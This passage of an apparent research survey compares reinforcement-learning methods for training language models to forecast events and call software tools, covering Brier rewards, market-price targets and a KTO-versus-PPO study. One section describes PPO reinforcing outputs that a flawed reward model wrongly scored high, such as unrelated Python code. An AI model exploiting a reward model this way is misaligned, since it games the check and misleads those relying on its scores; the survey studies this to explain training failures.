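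so GRPO trains the policy to be overconfident. Larger groups have the same problem when their forecasts are close together. Near a forecast of $m$, the Brier reward changes at a rate of $2m$ if the event doesn't happen and $2(1-m)$ if it does. These rates are what balance the two outcomes at the honest forecast, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels them.

Ranking forecasts by their distance from the outcome causes the same problem. The 5% forecast is closer to the outcome in 70% of comparisons, so DPO would learn to prefer it to the honest one, just as it would learn to prefer the risky action in the earlier example. Ranking is therefore a poor way to deal with this kind of noise.

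Training on rankings can still improve a model's forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* follows earlier work in which the same team generated pairs of forecasts with written reasoning, ranked the two forecasts in each pair by their distance from the outcome, and trained on the rankings with DPO. The training made two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, more accurate. A model that starts with poor forecasts can learn a lot from such pairs before overconfidence becomes its main problem.

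Dropping GRPO's division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or contain gibberish. For larger runs, the team added penalties for these faults and for missing explanations. With these penalties and about 100,000 questions, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme bands.

More data also nearly eliminated ReMax's lead. Combining seven predictions from ReMax gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.192 for GRPO without the division. That version of GRPO was slightly better calibrated, meaning its probabilities matched observed frequencies more closely. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

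These experiments don't test huge rewards. The paper says that because the Brier score is bounded, dropping the division is much safer than it would be with unbounded losses. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which used GRPO to train a forecaster that searches for information, also chose a Brier reward partly because its bounds reduce the variance of policy gradients.

Later work has continued to use policy gradients. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trained one forecaster with PPO and another with GRPO, using a separate model's rubric grades as the reward for both. These grades can reward good reasoning even when bad luck makes the forecast wrong, but they also introduce the grader's errors.

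### Replacing outcomes with market prices

Another way to deal with the noise is to score a forecast against a prediction market's price, which estimates the event's probability, instead of against the outcome. Levy used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models this way on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. The reward was the negative cross-entropy between the forecast and the price, with a minimum of −5 to prevent infinite penalties.

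| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

Scores closer to zero are better. All three small models overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the test measured agreement with market prices, which the small models had been trained to predict. The result doesn't directly show that they were better at predicting events.

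Levy also isolated the effect of random outcomes using grade-school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version of Qwen2.5 1.5B was rewarded based on how far its answer was from the correct one. A second was scored against a random outcome of 0 or 100, with the correct answer used as the percentage chance of 100. A third was rewarded only for correct formatting.

After 512 examples, the first version answered correctly about 75% of the time. The version trained on random outcomes reached about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs, and the version rewarded only for formatting reached 67.5%. The noisy reward was therefore no more useful than one that ignored the answer.

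Noise may not be the only reason. Levy used standard GRPO, and its division by the standard deviation also distorted the target. For example, when the correct answer was 40, the random outcome was 0 in 60% of cases, and on average the update favoured answers below 40. More data would not have corrected this. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that keeping the division weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training.

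Levy's attempt to train on real outcomes also failed, but these models, which looked up information in old versions of Wikipedia articles, ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blames the noise in the outcomes. The division doesn't easily explain this result, because we would expect it to cause extreme forecasts.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report a similar difficulty with predicting the winners of American football games in progress, where rewarding forecasts by the final result failed.

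Training on outcomes can also work, however. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B with outcome-based rewards in *Future-as-Label*. Its Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it outperformed the much larger Qwen3-235B. Market prices are therefore useful for reducing noise, but not necessary. They also exist only for questions that people trade on, and a model trained to match them will learn the market's mistakes.

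### KTO against PPO in tool use

The most lopsided result comes from Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*. They trained models to choose the right software tool and fill in its parameters. They took correct tool calls from an existing dataset and had a language model insert a typical mistake into each, such as a missing parameter. For KTO, they used the correct calls as desirable examples and the faulty ones as undesirable. For PPO, they used the same data to train a reward model.

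The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the Seal-Tools benchmark.

| Training | Correct tool | Correct tool and parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| PPO | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| KTO | 97.0 | 89.8 |

PPO made the model much worse than before training. The gap was similar for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 8.2 with PPO and 89.3 with KTO on tools and parameters together.

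The reward model was probably the cause. It was accurate on the dataset, but it gave a high score to an output that contained comments in the wrong format followed by unrelated Python code. Most of the faulty calls in its training data differed from the correct ones by only a few tokens, so that data probably included little text this bad. Because PPO trained on fresh samples, it could produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scored high and then reinforce them. KTO trained only on the fixed examples and never used the reward model.

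KTO also had better information, because half of its examples were known correct answers that it could learn to reproduce, while PPO was trained only on the reward model's scores for its own attempts. The result is good evidence against using PPO with a reward model that fails on new outputs. It provides little evidence about random noise or large scores, because the reward model's errors were systematic and nobody varied the scale.

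Cui and colleagues also argue that KTO suits this data better than DPO. When two outputs share nearly all their tokens, most of DPO's gradient cancels, and in their test DPO lowered the probability of both the correct and the faulty calls. Their argument for KTO assumes that the correct call gets more weight than the faulty one. But when $\lambda_D = \lambda_U$, KTO gives both the same weight at the start of training, so much of its gradient should cancel too.

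A fairer test of PPO would have replaced the reward model with a program that compared each of the policy's attempts with the correct tool calls already in the dataset. This would have given PPO a much more reliable reward.
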